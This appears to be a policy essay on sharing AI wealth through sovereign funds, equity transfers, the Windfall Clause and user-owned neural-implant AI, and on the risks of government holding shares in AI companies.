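Senator Bernie Sanders wants a fund that also has control over AI companies. In June he introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest ones, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If a $7 trillion fund paid out 5 percent a year, each American would get just over $1,000, about the same as Alaska's recent dividend. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Individuals would therefore get income, but they would have control over AI only through elected officials.

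*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports wide support for a 50 percent transfer. But Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

### What AI companies have offered

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a smaller role for the public through a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

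The fund's size would depend on how the government filled it. Altman has separately proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, as Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, recalls. If the fund kept all the shares, then after n years it would own

1 − 0.975ⁿ

of each company. That is about 40 percent after 20 years and just over half after 28.

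OpenAI's actual offer seems much smaller. It has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each American would get about $7 a year.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. The company suggests expanding public investment accounts if unemployment is about 5 percent, and expanding unemployment insurance if it reaches 10 percent. If it goes far higher, the company would consider a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways to share equity. Amodei has called for taxes on AI companies to help pay for a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Axios' *AI billionaires brace for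 pitchforks* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants the federal government to send people checks that amount to a "universal HIGH INCOME".

These offers would give people money but little say over AI. They may also serve the companies' interests. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Amodei has openly made a practical case to billionaires, warning that if they don't support a good tax, they'll get "a bad version designed by a mob".

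A company could also commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinarily large profit, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes for AI companies. In its illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of profits in the next band. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that made $200 billion would owe $800 million, or about 10 cents for each person on Earth. One that made $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion, or $31 each.

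The clause costs a company almost nothing unless it becomes enormously profitable, which makes it easier to sign now than later. But no leading AI company is known to have signed one, and OpenAI has dropped a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with any excess going to its nonprofit, but its 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

### Government as shareholder

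A government that owned AI stock would profit from the companies it regulates. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) argues that companies would compete for political favor and might change their models' answers to keep that favor. It also cites June 2026, when the Trump administration suddenly imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. That is a good reason to fear government control of AI, but the government imposed the controls without owning any shares.

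Sanders and Schneier are more worried that the companies would influence the government. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and they would rather tax data centers' energy use and build a public option. This is a serious problem for a fund that pays dividends, because voters who expect $1,000 a year from AI stock may oppose any rule that lowers the stock's price.

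The tax scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whom Avi-Yonah (2026) discusses, reply that a fund created by Congress would be more transparent than the stakes the administration has already taken in companies such as Intel. They note that public pension funds like California's CalPERS already own hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of private companies. But CalPERS, unlike the federal government, doesn't regulate AI or buy it for the army. The government could take non-voting shares, which would reduce the danger of political interference but give up the control that Sanders wants.

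His bill could also discourage investment. If investors put $100 into a startup that grows to be worth $150, and the government then takes half, they are left with $75. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, it covers companies with more than $200 million in AI revenue, and the bill seems to anticipate companies that qualify later. A growing startup would have a reason to keep its AI revenue from exceeding $200 million. The government could avoid much of this by paying half the cost of new investment in return for half the stock, though taxpayers would then share the losses.

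### Augmentation that its user owns

None of these funds or allowances would make a neural link's AI belong to its user. To own it in practice, she would need an implant that accepts any company's software, a decoder that runs on her own computer, and an open-weight model on hardware that she owns alone or with others. The open implant matters most, because an open-weight model is no use to someone whose implant won't connect to it. The law could require implant makers to accept other companies' software.

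A dividend could help pay for the rest. The $1,000 a year that Sanders promises would cover about 40 percent of the cost of a share in the 200-person server. If 500 people shared the server, the dividend would cover the full cost of a share, but each person would get less computing time. She would still need someone to repair the implant, so bonds and insurance for abandoned patients would matter even to a user who owned everything else.

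The AI she owned would probably be several months behind the frontier, and large companies could run better models at a much larger scale. But her employer couldn't switch it off during a strike, and its developer couldn't retire it. To have a say in what the large companies do with their own AI, she would need political power or voting shares, which a better implant wouldn't give her.
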